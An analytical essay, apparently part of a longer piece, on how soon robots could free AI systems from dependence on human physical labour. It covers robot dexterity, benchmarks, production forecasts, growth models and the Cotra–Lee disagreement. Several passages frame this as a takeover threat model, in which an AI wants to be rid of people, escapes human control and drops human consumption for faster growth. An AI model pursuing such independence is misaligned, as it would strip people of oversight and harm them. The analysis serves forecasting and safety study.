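If an AI depends on people for physical work, such as closing a circuit breaker, that gives them control over it only until robots can do the work too. How soon robots can do it depends on what is holding them back. If the main obstacle is the software that controls them, AGI might solve that quickly. If the limits of robot hands and motors and the cost of repairs matter as much, an AI that could do every remote job might still need electricians for decades.

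### Software or hardware

Companies already make humanoid robots, but the robots are not yet very useful, and Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra suspects that poor software limits them more than poor hardware, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Lee would not be surprised if the software were good enough within ten years, but he thinks the hardware falls short in two ways. Robot hands can't control force as well as human hands, so they struggle to pick things up without crushing them. Robots also wear out too fast. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

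Binder makes the fullest case that software is the main obstacle. People already fly drones and perform surgery by remote control, so an AI that could do all remote work could presumably operate machines too. People learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and Binder expects AGI to learn at least as fast. If he is right, the best way to judge what a robot's body can do is to see what it does when a person controls it. In a Wall Street Journal test, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry.

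These demonstrations probably understate what the robots' bodies can do, because clumsy controls cause some of the fumbling. But household chores take little strength, and Binder has seen no humanoid dig or use power tools. A short demonstration also doesn't show how long the robot would last, which is half of Lee's complaint.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even with perfect software, robots couldn't do everything people do. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can hold 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its makers call the world's most advanced five-fingered robotic hand, can hold 4. Better hands will need new motors and materials. An AI could suggest designs, but somebody would have to build them and see how they held up after a month of hard use.

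One reader replied that an AI clever enough to design robots could pilot existing ones, as human operators do. That works for jobs the robots are strong enough to do, and strength mainly limits robots with humanlike hands. The largest industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, but his argument about touch deserves attention. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized,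 she fumbles several matches and takes about four times as long.

Tesla and Figure, which make humanoid robots, planned in 2025 to train them on videos of people using their hands, but video doesn't record what a hand feels. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had long known how to record and transmit them, and that nobody has developed an equivalent for touch. He sees promise in academic work, such as an MIT device that attaches a touch-sensing robot hand to a glove. The wearer controls the robot's fingers and feels some of the resistance they meet while the device records the contact.

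Binder accepts that no robot matches the human hand but doubts that most jobs require one. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. This comparison slightly overstates what a robot could do with a similar hook, because the wearer can feel the pull of the cable and often has another hand. But a robot may not need to grip a tool at all, since an engineer can bolt a welding torch directly to its arm.

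The match experiment also partly supports Binder. The woman did light the match, and a robot that took four times as long as a person could make up the difference by working 168 hours a week instead of 40. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand, and in some jobs fumbling can cause damage as well as delay. For example, a dropped screw could short-circuit a live switchboard.

Robots have since done tasks without touch that seemed to need it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes visiting Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models to control robots. He had assumed that its robots used force sensors to spread peanut butter and put a key in a lock, but they had none. A camera on the wrist shows how far the rubber fingers and the object bend, and the model estimates the force from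 that. This is strong evidence that a robot can do without touch when it can see what it is doing, but it doesn't cover work the robot can't see, such as reaching behind a panel.

Touch sensors are also improving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with more than 1,000 sensors per fingertip, about as many as a person has. The sensors would still have to survive daily work. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, and expects robot hands to remain well behind human ones for at least another decade.

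### What robots have done without an operator

A robot video may show the best of many attempts, or a robot secretly controlled by a person. In September 2025, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set 15 household challenges with rules against some of these tricks. The robot had to work autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. Brooks, who works with Holson, described the challenges as things any eight-year-old could do.

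Holson expected the hardest of the 15 tasks to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), most tasks required less than nine hours of training data. The robots used a key, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. They succeeded on 52% of attempts on average, while a standard vision-language model without earlier robot training never succeeded.

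The company failed twice because of its hardware. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed to have peeled an orange using only its robot's hands, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Better software therefore accounted for most of the progress on Holson's challenges, though at least one seems to have required a better hand.

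In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson then set harder tasks, including hammering a nail flush with the wood, separating an egg using its shell and putting a cover on a duvet. They need more speed, strength or reach than the first set, and no robot had done any of them when Binder discussed them later in 2026.

A robot in a mine or a power station must work nearly every time, a higher standard than the one good attempt needed for a medal. Practice can make robots more reliable. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) let Physical Intelligence's robots attempt a task hundreds of times, had people correct some of their mistakes, and trained the model to favor actions that led to success. On the hardest tasks, this roughly halved failures and more than doubled successes per hour. The robots then succeeded at least 90% of the time at making espresso, assembling boxes, and folding T-shirts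 and shorts, but less often at folding more varied laundry.

Amin and colleagues ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, but it may have failed during that time. A robot that took 200 seconds per drink, the longest the test allowed, and failed one time in ten would fail about every 33 minutes. If a failure does no damage, the robot can try again, and with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would succeed within three attempts 99.9% of the time. In much repair work, however, a bad first attempt can break the part.

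Robots have also done much worse on tasks chosen by other people. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tested several models on real robots and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The best was π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, which averaged 43.7%:

| Task | Complete successes | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Place shoes on a rack | 90% | 90.5 |
| Arrange fruit in a basket | 80% | 82.8 |
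| Open a drawer | 40% | 60.5 |
| Plug in a network cable | 20% | 65 |
| Stick tape to a box | 10% | 29 |
| Make a vegetarian sandwich | 0% | 29.5 |

The cable result is the most relevant to keeping an AI running. The robot usually completed much of the task but seldom finished it, and a data center's network cable doesn't work unless it is fully plugged in. A version of π0.5 trained on many tasks together averaged only 17.7%.

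Newer models depend less on separate training for each job. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single model matched the company's specialist models at tasks involving laundry, espresso and boxes. The company also tested the model on folding T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though its training data had no examples of those arms doing so. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model succeeded 80% of the time. Human operators with an average of 375 hours' experience did no better on their first try with those arms.

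This is the best evidence so far for Binder's claim that AI will learn to operate unfamiliar machines as people do. But the company ran the test itself, on only one task, and the people would have improved with practice. The same model could not finish loading an air fryer until somebody talked it through the steps. An AGI could presumably do this coaching itself, as it might coach an untrained worker through an earpiece.

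People still stand by when these models do paid work. Ultra, a customer of Physical Intelligence, says a robot packed online orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy (Physical Intelligence, 2026). If that figure is a share of time, remote staff would have controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

Other companies have released less evidence that outsiders can measure. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes Figure's impressive videos of dexterous, full-body movement, but videos don't show how often a robot fails. The same is true of the videos Cotra mentions of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, which can cope with small disturbances to their surroundings.

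Athletic feats are an even worse guide to whether robots can do this physical work. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-meter record in August 2026 and then crashed into a padded wall.

Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other robot makers in October 2026 (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Later that month it still had no revenue and said that real-world applications "are not easy" (Dina, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, 2026). Holson thinks a robot trained on one sock and one table may fail with different ones, and that each step toward generality takes about ten times as much data.

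### Factories and building sites

Factories are the easiest places to automate because engineers can design the building around the machines. Companies have installed millions of robot arms, which weld, grind and lift with more force and precision than a person. Most of them repeat preprogrammed movements, and setting one up can cost several times as much as the arm. Binder expects AGI to remove most of that cost by programming the arms itself and stepping in when something unusual happens. Robots can already move parts around a building fairly easily, and Amazon has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses.

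The remaining manual work includes picking parts out of a bin, packing objects of different shapes and fitting components together. Specialized machines can do the skilled part of some of these jobs. For example, an automatic screwdriver detects a crossed thread from the resistance, but a person usually has to put the parts in front of it.

Robots fail most clearly with cables. Machines cut, strip and crimp the wires in a wiring harness, the bundle that connects the electrical parts of a car or a machine, but none can lay out a whole harness. A robot can plan its whole movement in advance when it handles a metal part, which keeps its shape, but a cable bends differently each time, and pulling one end moves the rest. Nearly every harness design is also different, so a machine built for one may be useless for the next. Cheap labor has given companies little reason to solve the problem. Binder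 is hopeful because video models are getting better at predicting how things move, but a robot needs to control the cable as well as predict its movement.

In construction, excavators already level the ground, pumps deliver concrete, and cranes raise steel frames and walls. Komatsu and Caterpillar sell autonomous trucks for mines, and Built Robotics makes autonomous excavators and pile-drivers. People still join buried pipes, tie reinforcing bars, and guide hanging beams into place and bolt them together. Binder thinks robots could do this because the pieces are large and the work is coarse. He imagines a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket.

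His case is weaker for construction than for factories. Nobody sells a general-purpose construction robot, and he admits he has not gone through the tasks one by one. He blames the lack of such robots on the lack of software to control them, which is plausible, but without the robots nobody knows how long they would last in mud and rain.

### Installation and repair

A repair robot has to reach the fault, diagnose it and fix it, working around any pipes and cabinets in the way. AGI should be good at diagnosis, as Google's software for broken servers already is. The physical part is harder because workers often have to work by feel, such as when they tighten a bolt inside a cabinet or connect a plug behind a metal flange. The wrist cameras that let robots spread peanut butter can't see these places, and most grippers have almost no sense of touch. A small camera on a flexible arm, like the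 ones mechanics use, might help, but it needs space too.

It is hard to apply enough force in awkward positions. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free. Binder suggests that a robot could clamp itself to the equipment or to a heavy weight on wheels, though neither would help much in a crawl space.

Companies could avoid many of these repairs by designing equipment for robots. A robot could pull out a failed module and slot in a new one, leaving the delicate work to be done at a bench elsewhere. Pins could guide the module into place, and connectors could face outward where a camera can see them. Airlines and data centers already replace whole modules to save time. New power stations and fabs could use such designs throughout, but an AI that took over today's grid would inherit decades of equipment designed for human hands. Replacing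 all of it would take far more labor than maintaining it.

Binder guesses that robots would fail at "a few percent" of tasks if AGI had to automate everything today, mainly work done by feel, cable routing and the most dexterous handling. If robots couldn't do 3% of the work of 20 million people, AI would still need the equivalent of 600,000 human workers. That is a large workforce for an AI to control in secret, even though 3% is a small share to an economist studying growth.

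### The last 1% of a job

Lee expects that even if a robot could do everything, companies would keep pairing simpler machines with people who bring them parts or repair them, because the simpler machines cost less and break down less often. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which were bringing lunch to people at George Mason University when he visited six years earlier. The technology worked, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human support and thin profits.

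The cost of repairs can decide whether a general-purpose robot is worth buying. Suppose one costs $20,000, lasts two years and needs $1,000 of work each time it breaks down:

| Time between breakdowns | Yearly cost of the robot |
|---|---|
| One week | $62,000 |
| One month | $22,000 |
| One year | $11,000 |

Burleigh put the median wage for American energy workers at $58,810. If the robot does one person's work, it costs slightly more than the person if it breaks down every week, as Lee imagines, and much less if it breaks down every month. A robot that worked at human speed around the clock could do the work of about four people and would be worth buying even if it broke down every week. In countries with low wages, it would have to be cheaper or more reliable.

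Lee's argument is strongest where one person can look after many machines. If a worker serves 100 machines in one building, that worker's wage adds only $588 a year to the cost of each, so the company saves little by automating the last 1%. But a remote substation that needs somebody on duty at all times takes 4.2 workers, who would cost about $247,000 a year. The scattered jobs that Lee thinks will keep people necessary may therefore be among those that companies most want to automate once a robot can do them.

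AGI could also take over part of the last 1% without any improvement in robots. When Ultra's packing robot gets stuck, a person takes control remotely, and AGI can by definition do remote work. People would still be needed only for problems that no operator could fix through the robot, such as a jammed machine that its arms can't reach.

Cost also matters less to an AI that wants to be rid of people than to a company. Such an AI might be willing to pay $62,000 a year for a robot that replaced a $58,810 worker. But while people still owned the factories, it would need to justify buying machines that lost money.

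Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. If they were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, companies could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take it as evidence that people will keep an essential role. Cotra would instead look at how much machines of any kind had taken over AI's supply chain.

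Cotra's measure is probably better, because robots don't need to look human to do the odd jobs. Brooks expects companies will soon put wheels and simple grippers on robots and still call them humanoids. The clearest refutation of Lee would be a mine or fab that ran for a year with nobody on site, even for repairs, at a lower cost than its competitors.

### Self-sufficiency without robots

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without first building large numbers of robots. Superintelligent systems could direct people and existing robots in biology laboratories to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines, often called nanobots, might be the size of microbes or smaller. Bacteria already build copies of themselves from simple materials, in some species in less than an hour. But no bacterium can make a chip or repair a power line, and nobody has a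 design for one that could.

Lee doesn't rule this out. He observes that living tissue can do things that steel and plastic can't, such as repair itself, and that engineers can build an airliner but not a bird. He thinks this suggests that matching the human body may require a new kind of technology, which could take decades to develop. Cotra's conclusion from the same idea is more worrying, because an AI that mastered such a technology could skip the slow process of making robots.

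The two also disagree about how quickly an AI far more capable than any human scientist could discover radically new technology, and there is little evidence to settle this. Forecasters can track how many humanoid robots exist and how often they drop things, but they have no such trend for machines that nobody has built, so Cotra finds it hard to justify giving this route a very low probability. Laboratory experiments would slow the work, because cells take time to grow however fast an AI thinks, but nobody knows how many experiments the AI would need. People would have to do many of them at first. If the work succeeded, it might end AI's dependence on people with much less warning than a growing robot industry would give, because a laboratory making such machines could look like any other.

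## How soon enough robots could exist

Self-sufficient AI will need a very large number of robots unless a laboratory finds an alternative to them. A new AI model can be running in data centers around the world within days, but robots take longer to deploy because factories have to build them from parts such as motors and gears. Even after somebody builds a robot that can do most physical work, AI will depend on people until there are enough of those robots.

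### What limits robot production

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Production of robot arms, which do useful work in factories, was about 570,000 in 2025 and takes about eight years to double.

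One estimate of how fast robot production could grow assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and is based on past surges in demand. The closest comparisons come from wars. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before its Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the rate rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

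By the end of 2027, companies might be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling production every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. If demand surged then, a speedup like the wartime ones would raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year, and after three years production would reach between 9 million and 34 million a year. Denain and Rivière give a range of 10 to 30 million.

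Wartime production is an imperfect guide to how fast robots could be made. A government at war can order a car factory to make tanks, while a robot company would have to buy the factory. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would attract more money than any of these weapons did.

The study's second method, based on factories and parts, gives lower numbers. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after groundbreaking, and Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory could take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, although a company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.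 That is a small workforce for a major industry, but it excludes the workers who make the parts.

The scarcest part is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, and the design in the study uses six per robot, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Another type, common in elbows, sets the same limit. Torque sensor output would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year and servo motor output to about 4.5 million, while cameras and batteries are plentiful.

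Reducers are much easier to make than chips. They don't need a clean room, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Better hands would use some of the extra reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Giving robots the dexterity that Lee thinks they lack might therefore mean building fewer of them.

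If demand surges at the end of 2027, the study concludes that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is "clearly achievable". Five to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They also depend on robots becoming broadly useful by the end of 2027, which would be very fast progress, since robots still need remote help to pack boxes.

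In their Epoch study, Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have deployed many capable ones. They also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, rather than a superintelligent AI. Both omissions make their estimates too low for a world in which AI can already do every remote job. AI 2027 describes production of a million robots a month after one year of expansion. That is 12 million a year, which Denain and Rivière would consider ambitious even after three years. Most of the difference has to come from the AI's management and from robots making more robots, and nobody has good evidence about how much either would help.

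### How long each robot lasts

How many robots are at work depends on how long they last as well as how many the factories make. If production is steady, the number at work is yearly production multiplied by the average working life in years. For 5 million robots a year:

| Working life | Robots at work |
|---|---|
| One week | 96,000 |
| One month | 417,000 |
| One year | 5 million |
| Three years | 15 million |

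If today's AI systems need 6.6 million people for hands-on work, as in the earlier example, and a robot working around the clock can replace four of them, roughly 1.6 million robots would be enough, provided they could do every task and were in the right places. There would be more robots than needed if each lasted three years, but if each lasted only a week, they would replace about 400,000 people and the AI would still need more than 6 million.

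Even with durable robots, factories making a steady 5 million a year would take three years to reach 15 million. If production had instead doubled every year until it reached that rate, factories would have made only about 6.3 million robots in the three years up to that point.

The one-week figure assumes that owners throw the robot away when it breaks, whereas Lee imagines one that they keep repairing. If another robot could replace a worn-out motor in ten hours, repairs would take up only about 6% of the fleet's time. But each robot would need 52 new motors a year, and the factories making them would need robots too. AI could therefore be self-sufficient despite frequent breakdowns if robots can do the repairs and making the parts takes little labor. If people have to do the repairs, building more robots creates more work for them.

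### Binder's model of robots building robots

Binder considers what happens after the period the Epoch study covers, once robots can build more robots. He estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, compared with once every few decades today.

As well as his input-output tables, he uses companion tables that record the buildings and machines each industry needs. Suppose the whole economy were a single industry that put everything it made into expansion. Its growth rate would be

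*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

where, for each dollar of yearly output, *a* is the value of the materials and energy it uses up, *d* is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and *k* is the value of the buildings and machines it needs. If *a* were 0.40, *d* were 0.10 and *k* were 0.80, the growth rate would be 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 a year, and output would double in ln 2 / 0.625, or about 1.1 years.

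These inputs are only an illustration. The full model does the same calculation for about 400 industries at once, using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann developed. It finds the mix in which all the industries can grow together fastest. In that mix, machinery makes up about 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no workers. Robots would remove the second constraint, since the economy could build workers instead of waiting for a new generation to grow up.

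The method has a good record with ordinary economies. Its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Predicting an economy without human workers is much harder, since nobody has ever observed one.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the complications one at a time. In the version below, plants run day and night except when they need maintenance:

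| What the model includes | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building factories and installing equipment | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

Consumption makes the largest difference. An AI that did not care about people could leave out the consumption in the last row, so growth would be fastest in the future that is worst for humans. Energy also matters, because cheap oil would run out by the time the economy had quadrupled. Running everything on solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5 years, before counting delays or consumption.

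In Binder's tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years. Growth would still be extremely fast, but the slowdown is larger than Binder implies when he says that such an increase would not significantly affect growth.

The growth model also depends on robots being durable. In the model, a robot costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If it had to be scrapped after one week, it would have done only $5,000 worth of work, and every new robot would make the economy poorer. Lee's complaint about durability therefore challenges the growth model as well as the robots.

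Chips may be a bigger gap. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that building more capacity could make up for long delays. But he admitted that his tables might hide the problem by including chips in a larger sector. An average for American electronics is a poor guide to how quickly the world could double its supply of EUV machines, which come from a single company. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to mass-produce. An AI might be able to use those to expand, though it would get less computing from each one.

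The estimate could also be too low. The model uses American production methods from 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes things that only people need, such as offices and drivers' cabs, and allows cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It also brings back some methods from as early as 1947, which took more labor but less equipment. With these changes, output doubles every four to eight months. Binder is fairly confident about the offices and less sure about the rest. At such speeds, construction delays matter more, because a factory that takes a year to build would miss at least one doubling.

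### Why growth would start slowly

Yearly doubling would begin only some time after robots became capable, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery. It would first have to build the machines that make robots and power stations.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition, holding consumption at or above today's level. It uses energy production to measure the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build. With realistic delays and saving, energy production first doubles in roughly four to five years. In one case, with half of output invested and a six-month construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

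The number of robots grows much faster because there are so few at the start. If plants ran day and night, there would be more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight, not counting construction delays. Binder finds this broadly similar to Epoch's estimate of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, once he allows for the time needed to build the first robot factories.

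These timelines assume that a planner directs investment as efficiently as possible. Real investors would make mistakes, compete for the same machine tools and wait for permits. But companies might have built many robots and power plants before full automation became possible, which would give the economy a head start.

The model's timeline starts only when AI and robots can do every job, and Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when that will be. Binder says that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects capable robots to follow from it, while Lee thinks the hardware could take decades longer. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it on a forum commented that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. That is a fair summary. If the model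 is right, a self-sufficient AI population could follow within several years of robots that can do every job, but the model can't predict when those robots will exist.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar describe a similar process in *The Industrial Explosion*, but they begin before robots can do everything. They divide it into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labor.** People still do the physical work.
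2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines take over the physical work, including making more robots.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build larger things, and can copy themselves faster because they are small.

AI could become self-sufficient during the second stage. In the first, industry might grow enormously while still needing a person for almost every physical task. That growth could bring self-sufficiency sooner, because people directed by AI could build the robot factories. AI 2027 describes roughly this scenario.

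*The Industrial Explosion* estimates the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so reinvesting all of it would double that stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because AI could manage factories better and run them day and night. They also calculate how soon a robot could earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. They lengthen this to allow for building new factories, then shorten it because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers, and end up with about a year.

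Later in the same note they say the first doublings would probably take "a few years", which fits better with the history they cite. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

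They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Prices in other industries suggest that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can in good conditions. But making more robots also requires building chip fabs, so this is more a guess about physical limits than a forecast.

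### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries without humans. Lee puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

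| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | More likely than not by early 2036 | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |
| What holds robots back | Mostly software | Hands, durability and repair costs |
| Robots needed | Millions | 100 million to a billion |
| Time to deploy them | Probably a couple of years at most within the AI industry | 10 to 20 years after a working prototype |
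| Technology other than robots | Could bring self-sufficiency sooner | Possible, but could take decades |

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Cotra said she expects that in the early 2030s AI will be able to do any remote task better than the best human experts. She thinks such systems could use human labor to build machines for themselves, and within perhaps one or two years might be able to make and repair everything they run on. She is very uncertain how hard this would be, but says that whenever she checks on robotics, it is progressing quickly because of large models and lots of data, as in other areas of AI.

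Lee's best evidence comes from companies whose robots worked but still spread slowly, such as Starship and, more tellingly, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By Lee's account, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them in more places.

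The comparison with Waymo is strong on reliability, because a robot that can do 99% of the tasks in a power station may be much further from doing the last 1% than it appears. The comparison is weaker on speed of adoption. Regulators have reason to be cautious about taxis, which carry the public through traffic, whereas a robot inside a fab mostly endangers expensive equipment. A fab also has more to gain from automation than a food delivery service does.

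Cotra replies that the AI industry is not a heavily regulated business selling to consumers, and that its culture favors new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If suppliers were slow to follow, the companies could buy them or build their own. And if the final abilities took several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems would have automated much of the supply chain in the meantime, so companies could install the newest systems quickly.

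Her argument is convincing for AI companies and fairly convincing for fabs, but it is harder to apply to the rest of the supply chain. Electricity is among the most regulated industries in most countries, and an AI company can't easily buy every quartz mine, chemical plant and pipeline it relies on. Self-sufficiency requires all of these to run without people, so its timing depends on the slowest to automate.

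Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for manufacturing is not much longer than the production studies suggest. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million would take about 12.6 doublings, which is nearly 13 years at one doubling a year, or nine and a half years at one every nine months. His forecast is so much later than Cotra's because he thinks the working prototype is still far off and that AI would need many more robots.

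Cotra's date leaves little room for delay if robots are the only route. If robots became able to do most physical work at the start of 2032 and production took as long to expand as in the Epoch study, it would reach several million a year by the end of 2034. By early 2036, there might be enough robots for a small AI population. If robots became this capable two years later, there would probably be too few by her date unless AI greatly sped up manufacturing. AI could well do so, and companies might already be making far more robots by then. But her forecast depends on the software, hardware and factories all arriving roughly on time.

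The two sides also draw on different periods of history. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change point to the last 150 years, when electricity, television and computers all arrived without pushing growth in rich countries much above 2% a year. Those who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth speeding up, most obviously in the Industrial Revolution. The slow camp thinks forecasters always overlook bottlenecks, while the fast camp thinks its critics name bottlenecks without checking how much they would slow things down.

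The objection about bottlenecks is stronger than usual here, because an AI cannot be self-sufficient if there is even one essential task that only people can do. By contrast, Binder points out that an economy can grow quickly with a few tasks left to people.

### What other forecasters expect from robots

No forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, asks directly about self-sufficient AI in its current robotics series. But several questions ask about abilities it would need. In mid-October 2026 the combined estimates were:

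| Event | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial robots can build IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 |
| Commercial robots can build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |
| Someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 60% | 21 |

A robot that could build a house would probably have to lay pipes and run cables, so the third estimate is the most relevant to maintaining AI's infrastructure. August 2032 would make Cotra's forecast difficult to meet but wouldn't rule it out. If Lee accepted that date for a working prototype, adding his 10 to 20 years of manufacturing would give a date between 2042 and 2052, well before his median, so his forecast depends on more than slow manufacturing. He may think that a robot able to build one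 house would be far from reliable, or that companies would keep paying people to do the last 1%.

On Metaculus, the estimated probability that a company will, before 2030, sell a general-purpose robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026. The 2025 figure appears alongside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), where 23 people expected companies to sell about 3.5 million household humanoids before 2031. Only 16,000 humanoids of every kind were made worldwide in 2025.

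These estimates all come from small groups, and people who choose to forecast robotics may be more excited about it than most. None of the questions covers how long a robot runs before it needs repair.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Lee would move his forecast earlier if humanoids progressed faster than he expected, and Cotra would move her forecast for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

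| Indicator | Who would watch it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids made each year | Both | About 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months |
| Price | Lee | About $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 and $20,000 for 1X's NEO |
| Time between repairs | Lee | Unclear, since the published trials last hours or a single shift |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | Touch sensors are improving, but Brooks considers jointed fingers too fragile for industry |
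| General-purpose control | Cotra | One model folded T-shirts with unfamiliar arms on 80% of attempts |
| Automation of AI's supply chain | Cotra | TSMC's first Arizona fab still employs about 3,000 people |
| People needed to sustain today's AI systems | Cotra | Tens of millions, which is her guess |

The stagnation that would worry Cotra has not happened, and robot software has improved quickly enough to support her view that software was holding robots back. The readings are much less informative about Lee's main concern, because hardly anyone publishes how often robots break down in daily work or what repairs cost. A year of repair records from a few hundred humanoids in an ordinary warehouse would help settle their disagreement more than another video of a robot doing a difficult task.

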